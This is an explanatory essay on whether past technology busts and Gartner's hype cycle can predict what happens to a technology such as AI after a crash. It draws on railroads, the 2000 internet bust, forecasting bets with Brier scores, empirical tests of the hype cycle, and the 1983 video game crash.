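# Do hype cycles and past technology busts predict what happens to a technology after a crash?

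## The argument from past busts, and what it would have to show

New technologies often attract money faster than they can earn it back. Investors bid up shares, companies borrow and build, and after some years prices fall and many companies fail. This happened to British railways in the 1840s, American railroads in 1873, home video games in 1983 and internet companies in 2000. All four technologies later grew far beyond their size at the crash, so people often cite them during a new crash as a reason for calm. Others conclude from the same crash that the technology was never any good. Both groups are predicting a technology's future from a fall in its market, and it is not obvious what either would need to know for the prediction to be sound.

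Part of the trouble is that people use the terms loosely. A bubble is a steep rise in asset prices followed by a steep fall, so strictly nobody can identify one until prices have fallen. A bust is a large fall in a sector's share prices, revenue or investment, and anyone using the word has to say which of these fell. A buildout is heavy investment in the physical equipment a technology needs, such as track, fibre-optic cable or data centres. *Tracking the AI Boom* (EconoFact, 2025) also uses "bubble" for a buildout that far exceeds what customers need at the time, and notes that financial and physical bubbles usually occur together.

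A recovery is the return of a stated measure to its earlier level or above. A technology is durable if it stays in wide use in the long run, whatever happens to the firms that first sold it and their backers. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, such as electricity or computing.

### The two arguments

The optimists' argument is mainly about timing. A railroad earns little until people have built towns, factories and supply chains along it, and its lenders want their money before then. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) uses American railroads as his model in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*. He thinks the country financed its railroads faster than they could earn money, but did not build too many of them. Railroad loans went bad in 1873 and caused a banking crisis and a long depression, yet the country kept adding track, and the growth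 slowed only briefly. The Sears catalogue, which let people across America order goods for delivery by rail, began to change retailing only in 1888.

Smith thinks AI could go the same way. In his "Railroad Scenario", companies borrow to build data centres, but the value takes ten years or more to arrive. The borrowers default, perhaps setting off a financial crisis, while developers go on improving AI. "AI itself would be fine," he writes. He calls this outcome "at least fairly likely", but says nobody knows how likely, because nobody knows how fast the value will come. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1984 to 1993 and says he gullibly believed the hype of that period, makes a related forecast in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology). He expects the current boom to play out like the earlier ones, and AI to take decades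 to show up in figures such as GDP growth.

A bolder version of the argument is that the boom itself is useful. The economist Brad DeLong presents this case for "productive bubbles" in *Bubbles Productive and Unproductive*. Nobody can know in advance what a transformative technology will return, and speculators pay for its infrastructure years before anyone has worked out, by trial and error, how to make money with it. The builders go bankrupt, but the infrastructure remains, and new companies eventually use it.

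Some people go further and treat the crash itself as good news. In November 2026, with US chip stocks more than a third below their June peak, the investor and columnist Gaurav Rastogi (2026), in *Dead Load*, described bulls who were citing George Soros's account of bubbles. In that account, a boom goes through repeated shocks, and each one it survives strengthens investors' belief, so the bulls saw the fall as a test and a time to buy. Rastogi thinks they have the theory backwards. Even if they had it right, the theory is about investors' beliefs and share prices, not whether the technology works. Gartner's hype cycle, a consultancy's curve on which expectations crash and then climb slowly to a plateau, can be read just as hopefully. A writer in The Conversation (2024) offered a milder form of this optimism, expecting AI to look more like an evolution than a revolution and considering that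 a much better outcome.

The pessimists have a better case than optimists usually admit. During a boom, investors' money lets companies sell below cost, and customers try products because everyone else is trying them. Sales from those years are therefore a poor guide to what people would pay if prices covered the full cost. When the money stops, sellers have to raise prices or close, and it becomes clear which customers wanted the product enough to pay more for it.

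The novelist and critic Cory Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, applied this to AI in a way that weakens the railroad comparison. Even someone who bought a bankrupt AI company's model and servers cheaply would still have to pay for the electricity behind every query, and Doctorow asked whether there would be enough paying customers to cover it. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), says that a calculator adds one and one in a single calculation, while a generative model may need a trillion. But Wu also agrees with the consensus that the technology will create a great deal of value in the long run, so whether AI can cover its high running costs still depends on how many customers it has. Demand has changed since 2023. Nathan Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate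 that AI infrastructure revenue now covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service.

Pessimists can point to virtual reality as a technology that people did not want. Meta spent $77 billion on its "metaverse" and the headsets improved, but by Smith's account hardly anybody wanted them outside gaming and a few niches. Smith does not expect this for AI, since most people who try AI find some reason to keep using it. Canals show that a technology can fail to come back even if it was never a fraud or a mistake. They worked and people used them, but according to EconoFact, railroads then made them redundant.

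The pessimists' argument is weakest where it judges the technology by a fall in share prices. When the seven biggest US technology companies lost $800 billion in value at the start of August 2024, James Meadway (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Actually That Amazing*, attributed the loss partly to fear of a recession and partly to a growing awareness that AI had been "dramatically overhyped". Sixteen months later, EconoFact described an extraordinary boom, with the same group of shares far ahead of the rest of the market. Other sceptics do not rely on share prices. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, bases his argument on the investment in data centres, which he expects to be socially and financially expensive when the bubble pops.

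### Four things that can fall

At least four things can fall in a technology crash: the sector's share prices, the number of firms, investment in new equipment, and use of the technology. They need not fall or recover together, though optimists and pessimists both tend to talk about "the crash" as one event.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country takes up a new kind of home battery.

| | At the peak | Two years later | Six years later |
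|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| Firms in business | 40 | 12 | 9 |
| Yearly investment | $20 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| Households with a battery | 5.0 million | 4.9 million | 11 million |

Anyone who bought the shares at the peak lost 85% in two years and was still down 40% after six. Most of the firms disappeared for good. But the number of households using the technology fell by only 2% and then more than doubled. The bust was both a financial catastrophe and a pause in the technology's adoption.

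It is a mistake to take the size of the fall from one row of the table and the recovery from another. "Batteries crashed 85% and came back twice as large" does this, because the row that doubled had hardly fallen, while the one that fell 85% did not recover. Many retellings of past busts combine figures in this way, so each is worth checking.

In real cases too, a technology can do well when its investors or the companies behind it do not. Krugman (2025) writes in *Technology Bubbles* that enthusiasts during Britain's Railway Mania were right about the technology, but shares tied to it lost most of their value. Airlines may be the extreme case. In *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, DeLong (2025) summarises Smith's argument that AI could turn out like air travel, which is enormously useful to passengers but earns almost no profit for anyone. If so, use of AI could grow for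 decades without investors ever getting their money back. Firms can also fail while the rest of their industry grows, as Netscape and MySpace did in EconoFact's examples. And a company can recover by abandoning the technology, so if Meta prospers after turning away from virtual reality, that would not mean headsets had recovered.

Smith's track mileage also calls for some caution. Total mileage shrinks only if somebody closes or tears up track, so it can keep rising while investment collapses. Miles added each year would measure investment better, and freight and passengers carried would measure use better.

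### What a real prediction needs

Smith quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "in the fullness of time" the spending on AI will be more than justified. That may be true, but the prediction has no deadline, so no event could show it to be wrong. To make a prediction that other people can check, a forecaster must choose a class of past cases before looking at how they ended, define an outcome that two honest judges would call the same way, and give a date and a probability.

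The choice of past cases can determine the forecast. Krugman notes that several observers of AI rely heavily on electrification, which took decades to deliver its benefits. He thinks it is a good example but wants equal weight given to others, including the computer-driven rise in productivity that faded disappointingly early. The forecast also depends on which outcome is counted. Warren and Gildea report that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust. That base rate (the share of cases with a given outcome) measures how often such booms end in busts, not how often the technologies succeed or fail afterwards.

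Stating the outcome is harder than it sounds, as the betting on an "AI bubble" in 2026 shows. For Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a question on a forecasting site, a sustained fall of 20% in seven big technology stocks within three months is enough for a yes. The betting market Polymarket set a far higher bar. Under its rules, copied in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by*, three of six events have to happen, among them a halving of Nvidia's share price, a 40% fall in a fund of chip stocks, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the purchase of OpenAI by another company. (It is not clear why that last one belongs on the list. A purchase could be a triumph for OpenAI's shareholders.)

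On October 10, the Polymarket price implied a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) wrongly presented this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". AI stocks can fall a long way without meeting Polymarket's threshold for a burst. By late November, Nvidia was 48% below its high, according to figures in James Mackintosh's *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026). That was a heavy loss for a recent buyer, but still just short of the threshold.

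Vaguer questions are harder to score. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) required a fall of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic", although Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. The question's author added that the burst might not be clear for six to twelve months but would be unmistakable in hindsight. It is hard to see how anyone could score an answer on a fixed date.

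Two forecasters, Remmelt and Marcus, did better in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They agreed on revenue thresholds of $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic and $8.5 billion in a quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business, with the last quarter of 2026 as the deadline. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. Remmelt had first proposed measures of investment, but Marcus wanted to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs could move. In the discussion of the bet, Remmelt concedes that revenue is a rather indirect measure of what he has in mind, so even this bet does not directly test what they disagreed about.

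Because both men gave probabilities, anyone can score their forecasts. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Remmelt loses the bet, he scores 0.25² = 0.0625 and Marcus scores 0.04² = 0.0016. If Remmelt wins, he scores 0.75² = 0.5625 and Marcus scores 0.96² = 0.9216. One bet proves little, since a person who gives an event a 25% chance expects it not to happen three times in four. Telling good judgement from luck takes a series of such forecasts, and people who argue from past busts have seldom left such a record.

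### Three claims that people run together

Someone who responds to a technology's crash by saying "the internet crashed too" could be making any of three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

People who cite past busts could mean that a technology can still succeed after a bust. One example, such as the American railroads, is enough to prove this and to refute anyone who thinks a crash guarantees failure. But pessimists can cite the canals to show that a technology can also fail after a bust. Both claims are true, so trading examples does not advance the argument.

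People who cite past busts could mean that success usually follows a bust. To support that, they would have to count all the busted technologies, including the forgotten ones, and find that more than half went on to succeed. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said in remarks Smith quotes that there "probably is a bubble" but that businesses, ideas and technologies endure after bubbles pop. Some plainly do, but a few famous survivors can't show that most do.

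Or they could mean that a bust makes success more likely, as "a crash is a good sign" implies. Even a full count of busts can't show this, because the claim also depends on how often technologies succeed when they boom and never crash. Suppose 100 technologies boom. Forty go bust, and 24 of those (60%) prove durable. The other 60 never go bust, and 48 of those (80%) prove durable. Success usually follows a bust in this example, but an observer who learns of a bust should still lower the chance of durability from 72%, the figure for the whole group, to 60%.

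Other numbers would give the opposite result. If 12 of the 40 busted technologies last (30%) and only 6 of the other 60 do (10%), then most busted technologies fail, but they are still more likely to last than the others. That could happen if only technologies with real promise attract enough money to crash. But then the money would be the sign of promise, and an observer could have seen it before the crash.

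The case for productive bubbles has the same limit. In the version DeLong presents, speculation was useful because it paid for track to be laid early. The bust may have helped later companies get that track cheaply, but the theory does not depend on this. Someone could accept the whole theory and still have no reason to welcome a crash unless there were evidence that technologies did better after a crash than similar ones that boomed and did not crash.

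## Gartner's hype cycle and the tests of it

Many people who expect a technology to recover after a crash have in mind Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau. If most technologies followed this path, it would be reasonable to expect one in the trough to recover. A few famous survivors don't justify that expectation, because they don't show how often technologies recover.

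### From two curves to one

The idea began as advice to the managers of corporate computing departments. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, the consultant Howard Fosdick (1992) drew two curves over the same period. One showed a technology's usefulness to these departments, which rose, matured and eventually declined. The other showed its publicity, which Fosdick proposed to measure by signs such as trade-press articles, conferences and the wording of vendors' advertisements. Publicity peaked first, and the press had moved on to other subjects by the time the technology was really useful.

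Fosdick's best example was DB2, an IBM database program. IBM announced it in 1983, but it wasn't usable until 1987. By 1990 it led its market. Press attention was highest between 1983 and 1985. When 6,000 sites were running DB2, speakers at database conferences were mostly talking about other things. Fosdick blamed the incentives of everyone involved, including his own. As an industry analyst, he could earn more from a flashy talk on trends than from a practical one on DB2.

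Fosdick drew the usefulness curve for a technology that succeeds, and he admitted that he could not verify the figure quantitatively. He did not assume that hyped technologies succeed. He wanted to help managers tell which ones would, and advised them to look for companies that had already used a product successfully or for a nonprofit users' group.

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, turned this into the hype cycle in a January 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. The report refers to the "inevitable cycle of hype and disillusionment" in a sentence quoted in Word Spy's *hype cycle* entry. Fosdick has since complained that Gartner often used his idea without crediting him. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a guide for Gartner's clients, does name him among those who had noticed that hype comes before maturity. Fenn later described the curve modestly as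 "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022).

Gartner's main change was to merge the two curves into one line. The line is the sum of a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rise and fall early, and an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which starts low, steepens and levels off. In an invented example, hype peaks at 80 in year 2, and maturity climbs towards 50, passing the halfway mark in year 7. The height of the line in year *t* is then 80·e^(−(t−2)²/2) + 50/(1 + e^(7−t)).

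| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | 80 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maturity | 0 | 2 | 6 | 25 | 48 |
| Sum | 80 | 13 | 7 | 25 | 48 |

The bottom row has Gartner's shape. If the technology never works well enough to sell, the maturity row stays at zero and only the hype row is left. In year 4, expectations are at 13 for the technology that will succeed and 11 for the one that will fail, so an observer who knew only the level of expectations could hardly tell them apart. The whole recovery comes from the maturity row, so anyone who draws the full curve has already assumed that the technology will work.

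The meaning of the vertical axis is also unclear. Linden and Fenn label it "visibility", while other versions use "expectations". Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, call the measure equivocal and doubt that it applies equally to everyone with a stake in a technology. Linden and Fenn say that media hype drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive most of the second. So the fall is largely in press attention and the later rise is largely in use, and it is an error to treat a rise in one measure as a recovery from a fall in the other. In Fosdick's DB2 example, the product did very well even though press attention never recovered.

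### The five stages, and how Gartner places a technology

A cycle starts with a trigger, such as a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist then. As publicity grows, the first products appear, and they are usually expensive and hard to use. Linden and Fenn's example is the Bluetooth headset, which cost $200 in 2002, although they expected its chip to eventually cost about $5. Near the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups crowd in to exploit the publicity, but most companies are still only looking at the technology, and the first investors may be ready to sell.

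Then the early products disappoint, some trials fail in public, and the press loses interest, except for occasional cautionary tales. Many suppliers merge or close in the trough of disillusionment. Survivors improve their products using early customers' feedback, and investors can buy into them cheaply. On the "slope of enlightenment", second- and third-generation products arrive and more cautious companies start trying them. The "plateau of productivity" begins when mainstream adoption takes off.

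Linden and Fenn give adoption levels for these stages, which people who cite the curve seldom mention. At the peak, almost nobody has adopted the technology. Adoption is often well under 5% of the possible market when the slope begins, and the plateau starts at about 30% of the target audience. The hype cycle therefore describes products that few people have bought yet. If a sector's shares crash when a third of its intended users already have the product, the technology is not in a trough of disillusionment by Gartner's definitions.

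Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs. Early on they go mainly by how much hype surrounds it, and later they give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption. A technology can have different positions for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) gave three positions to Web services, which let programs work together over the internet. Their use inside a company was leaving the trough, use between trusted partners was at the bottom of it, and use with anyone was still overhyped.

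That allows for real differences between markets, but it also gives analysts a lot of freedom, and they make many of these judgements. By 2005, more than 300 analysts were placing over 1,600 technologies on 68 charts, according to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005). CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* gives a later figure of more than 100 charts a year. Gartner (2026) published its latest AI chart in October.

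The analysts also estimate how long each technology will take to reach the plateau. In the 2003 guide, a normal technology takes five to eight years. A "fast-track" one takes two to four, usually because it is simple, valuable and runs on equipment people already have. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as e-mail and the internet, may take one or two decades because they depend on new science, new infrastructure, scarce skills or a change in how businesses work. Linden and Fenn write that many of these, such as AI, biometrics and video on demand, seem to be perpetually emerging.

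### What researchers found

Academics have tested the curve less than its fame suggests. Shi and Herniman found that most empirical studies have been attempts to confirm that hype cycles exist, using patents, news coverage or online searches to measure visibility. Few researchers have tried to explain why hype rises and falls, or how it relates to later adoption.

In the most direct test, *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's successive reports. Under the model, each technology should have entered near the trigger and moved through the stages in order, but they found "incongruences", including technologies that appeared on the plateau without having gone through the earlier stages in Gartner's reports. To avoid relying only on Gartner's placements, they also compared three of the technologies (tidal power, coal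 gasification plants and solar panels) with news and search data.

If Gartner's own records do not show technologies moving through the stages in order, a technology's place in the trough is a poor guide to where it will go next. The test is limited, though, because power plants take a long time to plan and build, and some of the 46 may have been partway through a slow cycle when the study ended. Dedehayir and Steinert suggest that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's cycle.

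Järvenpää and Mäkinen looked for the hype cycle in DVD, MP3, Bluetooth and Blu-ray, all of which reached a mass market. The sample contains no failures, a problem known as selection on the outcome. The study can still show how publicity changes over time, but not how often hyped technologies fail or recover.

In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied three very different cases: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones. Internet calls are now ordinary, gene therapies treat a limited number of diseases, and the superconductors are still a specialist product. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another. For example,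 a setback for one project may or may not damage hopes for the whole field. If hype patterns vary that much, no single curve can show where a technology stands.

Ruef and Markard studied stationary fuel cells and found that media attention can fall without expectations falling. Journalists may drop a subject because it is no longer new, while the engineers and investors working on it are as hopeful as before. Researchers who count news articles can therefore mistake a drop in coverage for a trough of disillusionment.

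One study avoided this by recording what people predicted. Alkemade and Suurs, whose work Shi and Herniman summarise, analysed several thousand statements of expectation about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies they examined. This is decent evidence that expectations can swing in the way Fenn described. But about nine years is a short time to judge whether a fuel recovers, particularly since Gartner allows a normal technology five to eight years and a slow one up to twenty.

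Academic work supports the left side of the curve, overexcitement followed by disappointment, much better than the right side, recovery. Studies have found the early pattern in quite different fields, but the best available evidence on what share of technologies then recover comes from an investor and a newspaper.

### Counting the ones that came back

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany could not find a review of Gartner's old charts, so he wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) covers more than 200 technologies. The results were mixed, starting with the first chart, from 1995. It included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, and emergent computing, which is now almost forgotten. It also showed speech recognition as nearly ready, when it needed decades more work.

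Mullany reviewed every one of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. His firm, Icon Ventures, judged that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe otherwise partly because they unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were, and partly because they are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

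With this method, it is hard to tell why a technology has dropped off the chart. Some plainly failed, but others may have been removed because the emerging-technologies chart has limited room (44 entries in 2005, according to Out-Law News). Linden and Fenn also describe technologies that merge, split or become an invisible part of other products, so a technology could disappear from the chart while doing well under another name. Technologies can also enter the chart partway through the cycle. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies, points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, without having gone through a peak.

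The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and some calculations of its own, and published the two figures that people now quote most. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. (The article dates from about August 2024. A repost of *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* carries the date November 12, 2025, but the news site OODA Loop had already picked the article up by October 2024.)

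The Economist counts a technology towards the fifth only if it had a bust and then recovered, so the other four-fifths are not all failures. Cloud computing, solar power and social media, by its account, all became widespread without a bust, which is evidence against the hype cycle. Together, the two figures imply that only about half of all the technologies entered the trough.

The six-in-ten figure is more relevant to someone in the middle of a crash, and it contradicts Gartner. Fenn had assured clients in 2002 that "most technologies do emerge from the trough, albeit at different speeds". But The Economist's figure is an estimate that involves a good deal of judgement. The article gives neither the number of technologies counted nor the rule for deciding which had risen. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor whom The Economist interviewed, called the underlying material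 "vibe-based data". Even cloud computing is disputed, since a Gartner analyst in WHYY's *Believe the hype* describes it as having suffered from negative hype. Reclassifying a few technologies like it would raise the share that recovered.

The number of failures also depends on when they are counted. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the "ghost" technologies, which basically worked but did not have enough interested users. A count that year would have included it as a failure, yet it is now one of the main ways people watch films and television. The Economist's examples of technologies that had not returned were Web3 (a plan to rebuild online services on blockchains), 3D printers in the home and carbon nanotubes, and it said they might still do so. So "do not rise again" can only mean that they had not risen by 2024. Some of the six in ten may still recover, although a recovery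 that takes twenty years would do little for most investors.

A third figure supports the same conclusion but deserves less weight. Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, reports that 31% of technologies at the peak eventually reach mainstream adoption, after an average wait of at least seven years, but gives no method or source. The figure is also not directly comparable with the other two, because it starts from technologies at the peak rather than from all technologies or those already in the trough.

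The best available estimate is that fewer than half of the technologies in Gartner's trough had recovered by the time someone checked. A fair recount could move this rough figure by ten percentage points or more in either direction. The estimate does not fit the common belief that technologies normally recover after the trough.

### The 2002 chart, two decades later

Fenn's June 2002 article is a useful check on the hype cycle because it names technologies and gives reasons for where it places them. The dot-com boom had ended by then, and Fenn remarked that the trough was unusually full of technologies that had entered the market during the late-1990s investment boom. The article discusses seven technologies that were past the peak.

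| Technology | Position in 2002 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer computing | Trough | Runs file sharing and cryptocurrencies, but most business systems still use central servers |
| WAP, a simplified internet for mobile phones | Trough | Obsolete; phones use the ordinary web |
| Electronic payments | Trough | Routine, online and in shops |
| Bluetooth | Slope | Standard in phones, headphones and cars |
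| Internet telephony | Slope | Routine for both private and business calls |
| Wireless networks (Wi-Fi) | Entering the plateau | Standard in homes and offices |
| Virtual private networks | Entering the plateau | Routine in companies, and also sold to consumers |

Five of the seven technologies are clear successes, but this is weak evidence for the hype cycle because four of the five were already on the slope or the plateau when Fenn wrote. Those four had survived the trough or missed it, and technologies that had failed there were no longer around to discuss. Only the three that were in the trough are a test of whether technologies get out of it. Of these, electronic payments succeeded and WAP did not. Peer-to-peer computing counts as a success if one expected a useful technique, but not if one expected a new way of running business computers.

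That is one or two recoveries out of three. If each technology in the trough had a 40% chance of recovering, as The Economist's figure implies, and their fates were independent, two or more out of three would recover about 35% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both The Economist's estimate and Fenn's claim that most technologies emerge, and three cases are too few to decide between them.

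Whether a technology "came back" can depend on how broadly one names it, so the name has to be fixed before anyone looks at the outcome. WAP is the most instructive example. It failed as a standard, and Fenn said at the time that its first version could already be considered a failure, but its purpose, using the internet on a phone, succeeded more than almost anyone expected. In 2002, someone betting on "WAP" and someone betting on "the mobile internet" might both have said that they were betting on the same thing, but only the second would have won. Wi-Fi had a smaller version of this problem. Fenn expected companies to start deploying a variant called 802.11a widely in 2003, but most buyers chose another, 802.11g, which worked with the equipment they already had.

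Fenn also attached dates and probabilities to some forecasts, which few users of the hype cycle do. The article gives a 60% chance that fuel cells would have 30% of the market across a wide range of portable consumer electronics by 2010. They did not come close. It also gives an 80% chance that transistors built up atom by atom would not start competing with silicon ones until after 2010, and they had not done so by then. The Brier scores are 0.36 for the first forecast and 0.04 for the second, an average of 0.20. Someone who answered 50% to both would have done slightly worse, at 0.25. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, but with a few hundred in this form, Gartner or its critics could find out how good its analysts are.

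### Whether any outcome could count against the curve

Gerard complains that people promoting a failing technology, in his experience often a blockchain product, use the curve as an excuse. They say the technology is in the trough, so success must follow. He thinks this is an especially silly time to invoke the hype cycle, because a technology in the trough has yet to show it has any substance. The invented example above supports his point, since the future success and the future failure looked almost the same in year 4.

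Whether the curve can be refuted depends on which claim it is taken to make. The claim that every technology passes through all five stages is easy to refute, and Linden and Fenn do so themselves when they write that instant messaging and text messages became widespread without going through the peak or the trough. The claim that a technology in the trough will recover is harder to refute because it sets no deadline. Linden and Fenn allow that some technologies take decades. One that has not recovered after fifteen years can be called a long-fuse technology or a "phoenix", their name for technologies such as AI and biometrics that repeatedly alternate between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

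Analysts can also avoid counting a forecast as wrong by redefining the technology's target audience. The plateau begins at about 30% of that audience, but Linden and Fenn say that the audience may change and sometimes shrinks to a niche. In 2003 their examples of technologies reduced to niches included virtual reality and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Suppose a company hopes to sell headsets to 100 million households but sells 1 million, or 1% of its target, nearly all to keen gamers. If analysts later decide that the real audience was 3 million keen gamers, the same sales amount to about a third of the audience, and the technology is on its plateau.

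So the charge is fair against the general claim of recovery, but less so against the individual entries. An estimate that a named technology will reach the plateau in two to five years is a forecast that anyone can check, provided that the audience stays fixed and Gartner's later revisions don't replace the original date.

Gartner can reasonably reply to some of this that it does not say every technology recovers. Gerard quotes a 2018 Gartner report with a category called "obsolete before plateau", for innovations that will fail in the market or lose to a competitor. He treats it as a grudging admission, but the 2003 guide already described technologies that become "extinct" before the plateau. In that guide, Linden and Fenn call the excitement and the disillusionment inevitable, but not the recovery. More recently, a speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* said only that a technology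 "might actually reach" the plateau.

Gartner can also say that critics mistake the chart's purpose. Linden and Fenn present it as a snapshot for companies deciding when to buy. They tell clients not to adopt a technology just because it is at the peak, or drop one just because it is in the trough. To set priorities, they recommend other tools that rate technologies against each other. Gartner still describes the chart as a way to avoid both "giving up too soon" and "hanging on too long", and the second warning makes sense only if some technologies don't recover. A buyer can follow this advice without a view on the odds of recovery, since a small trial costs little and the buyer can stop.

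This is a good defence of the written advice, but not of the drawing, which most people see without the text. The drawing has a single line that always goes back up. Fenn's remark that most technologies emerge from the trough reinforced the impression that recovery is normal. That was a claim about frequency, and Gartner, with its thousands of past placements, was better able than anyone to support it with a count.

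Gartner's admirers also say that it predicted the dot-com bust in its 1999 hype cycle for e-business. If so, the firm deserves some credit, because plenty of people in 1999 did not expect a bust. The prediction also fits the research, which suggests that overexcitement followed by disappointment is common enough to be worth predicting. But a firm that predicts disappointment for almost everything fashionable will be right about some famous cases, so we can't judge how impressive this forecast was without also counting the predicted troughs that never came. Even a correct forecast of the bust doesn't show that Gartner could tell e-business would recover, because the line on a standard hype cycle climbs out of the trough whatever the technology, as it did for WAP.

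## The video game crash of 1983

A general curve can't show whether a particular technology will recover, so people often argue from single cases. Video games are a popular example because the fall was so steep. American revenue from television consoles and their cartridges dropped roughly 97% between 1983 and 1985. People often contrast that drop with the later success of video games as a whole, which became one of the world's largest entertainment businesses, but the 97% figure covers only one kind of product in one country.

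### The shakeout of 1977

The first home consoles could play only the games built into them, mostly versions of Atari's table-tennis game Pong. From 1976, manufacturers could buy a single chip that performed most of a console's functions, and dozens of companies released nearly identical machines. Atari alone sold more than a million home units in 1976, according to Current's *A History of WCI Games / Atari / Atari Games / Atari Holdings* (2008), a chronology compiled mainly from documents of the period. In 1977 supply exceeded demand, prices fell, and most of the imitators stopped making consoles. Good sales figures for this bust are scarce, so its depth is uncertain.

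Pong machines never returned after the 1977 bust, but the home video game business grew again with consoles that played games from interchangeable cartridges. Atari launched its version, the VCS (later renamed the 2600), in 1977. It sold modestly until 1980, when a home edition of the arcade game Space Invaders quadrupled its sales. Whether the technology recovered therefore depends on whether it is defined as Pong machines or home video games, and the same problem arises with WAP and the mobile internet on Gartner's 2002 chart.

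### How the shops filled up

American consumption of video games, including arcade machines, roughly doubled each year on average between 1978 and 1982, from $215 million to $3.7 billion, according to *A Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Video Game Industry* (Watkins, 1984), a report for the US International Trade Commission.

Shops could not get enough stock in 1980 and 1981, so they learned to order more than they wanted. The historian Alex Smith, who has interviewed many of the executives involved, describes this in the Video Game History Foundation's *Alex Smith Discusses They Create Worlds*. A retailer that expected to sell 200,000 copies of a game would order 400,000, assuming the manufacturer would send half. Some retailers also placed orders with two distributors at once. This worked while supply was short, but once manufacturers had expanded enough to fill the orders, shops received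 far more than they could sell.

Manufacturers had trouble foreseeing the crash. Cartridges took about three months to make, so companies had to estimate a season's sales in advance. Mattel, which had about 15% of the market, received orders worth around a billion dollars. Its electronics president told Alex Smith that the company knew this number was too high, but not what the right number was. Atari, which had 70% to 75% of the market, also did not match payments to the customers who had made them, so it could not tell when a retailer asking for more games had not yet paid for its previous order.

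Meanwhile, other companies had started making games for Atari's console. Four former Atari programmers founded the first independent publisher, Activision, in 1979. Atari sued, but settled in 1982 in return for royalties. The console did not block outside games, so anyone who worked out its hardware could publish for it. By the end of 1982 at least 30 firms were competing, according to Time's *Video Games Go Crunch!* (1983). One of them, a division of Quaker Oats, closed after a year without a hit.

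The surplus of cartridges was probably between 40% and 100% of a year's demand, which was enough to wreck prices even at the low end. Activision's chief executive, Jim Levy, estimated that the industry made more than twice as many cartridges in 1982 as people wanted, but his estimate rested partly on an assumption that each of some 50 companies had made one or two million. A Goldman Sachs analyst said in 1983 that demand had risen 100% and output 175%. If supply and demand had matched a year earlier, output was now about 38% above demand (275 ÷ 200). Time reported an unsold inventory of some 35 million games, more than half of the previous year's sales.

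Small publishers had no money to refund shops for unsold games, so the shops put them in discount bins. Games that had cost $30 went for as little as $5.99. Parents bought most of the cartridges, and few would pay $35 or more for a new game when they could get five old ones for less. This hurt sales of good games too. Activision lost an estimated $3 million to $5 million in three months of 1983 despite having two hits.

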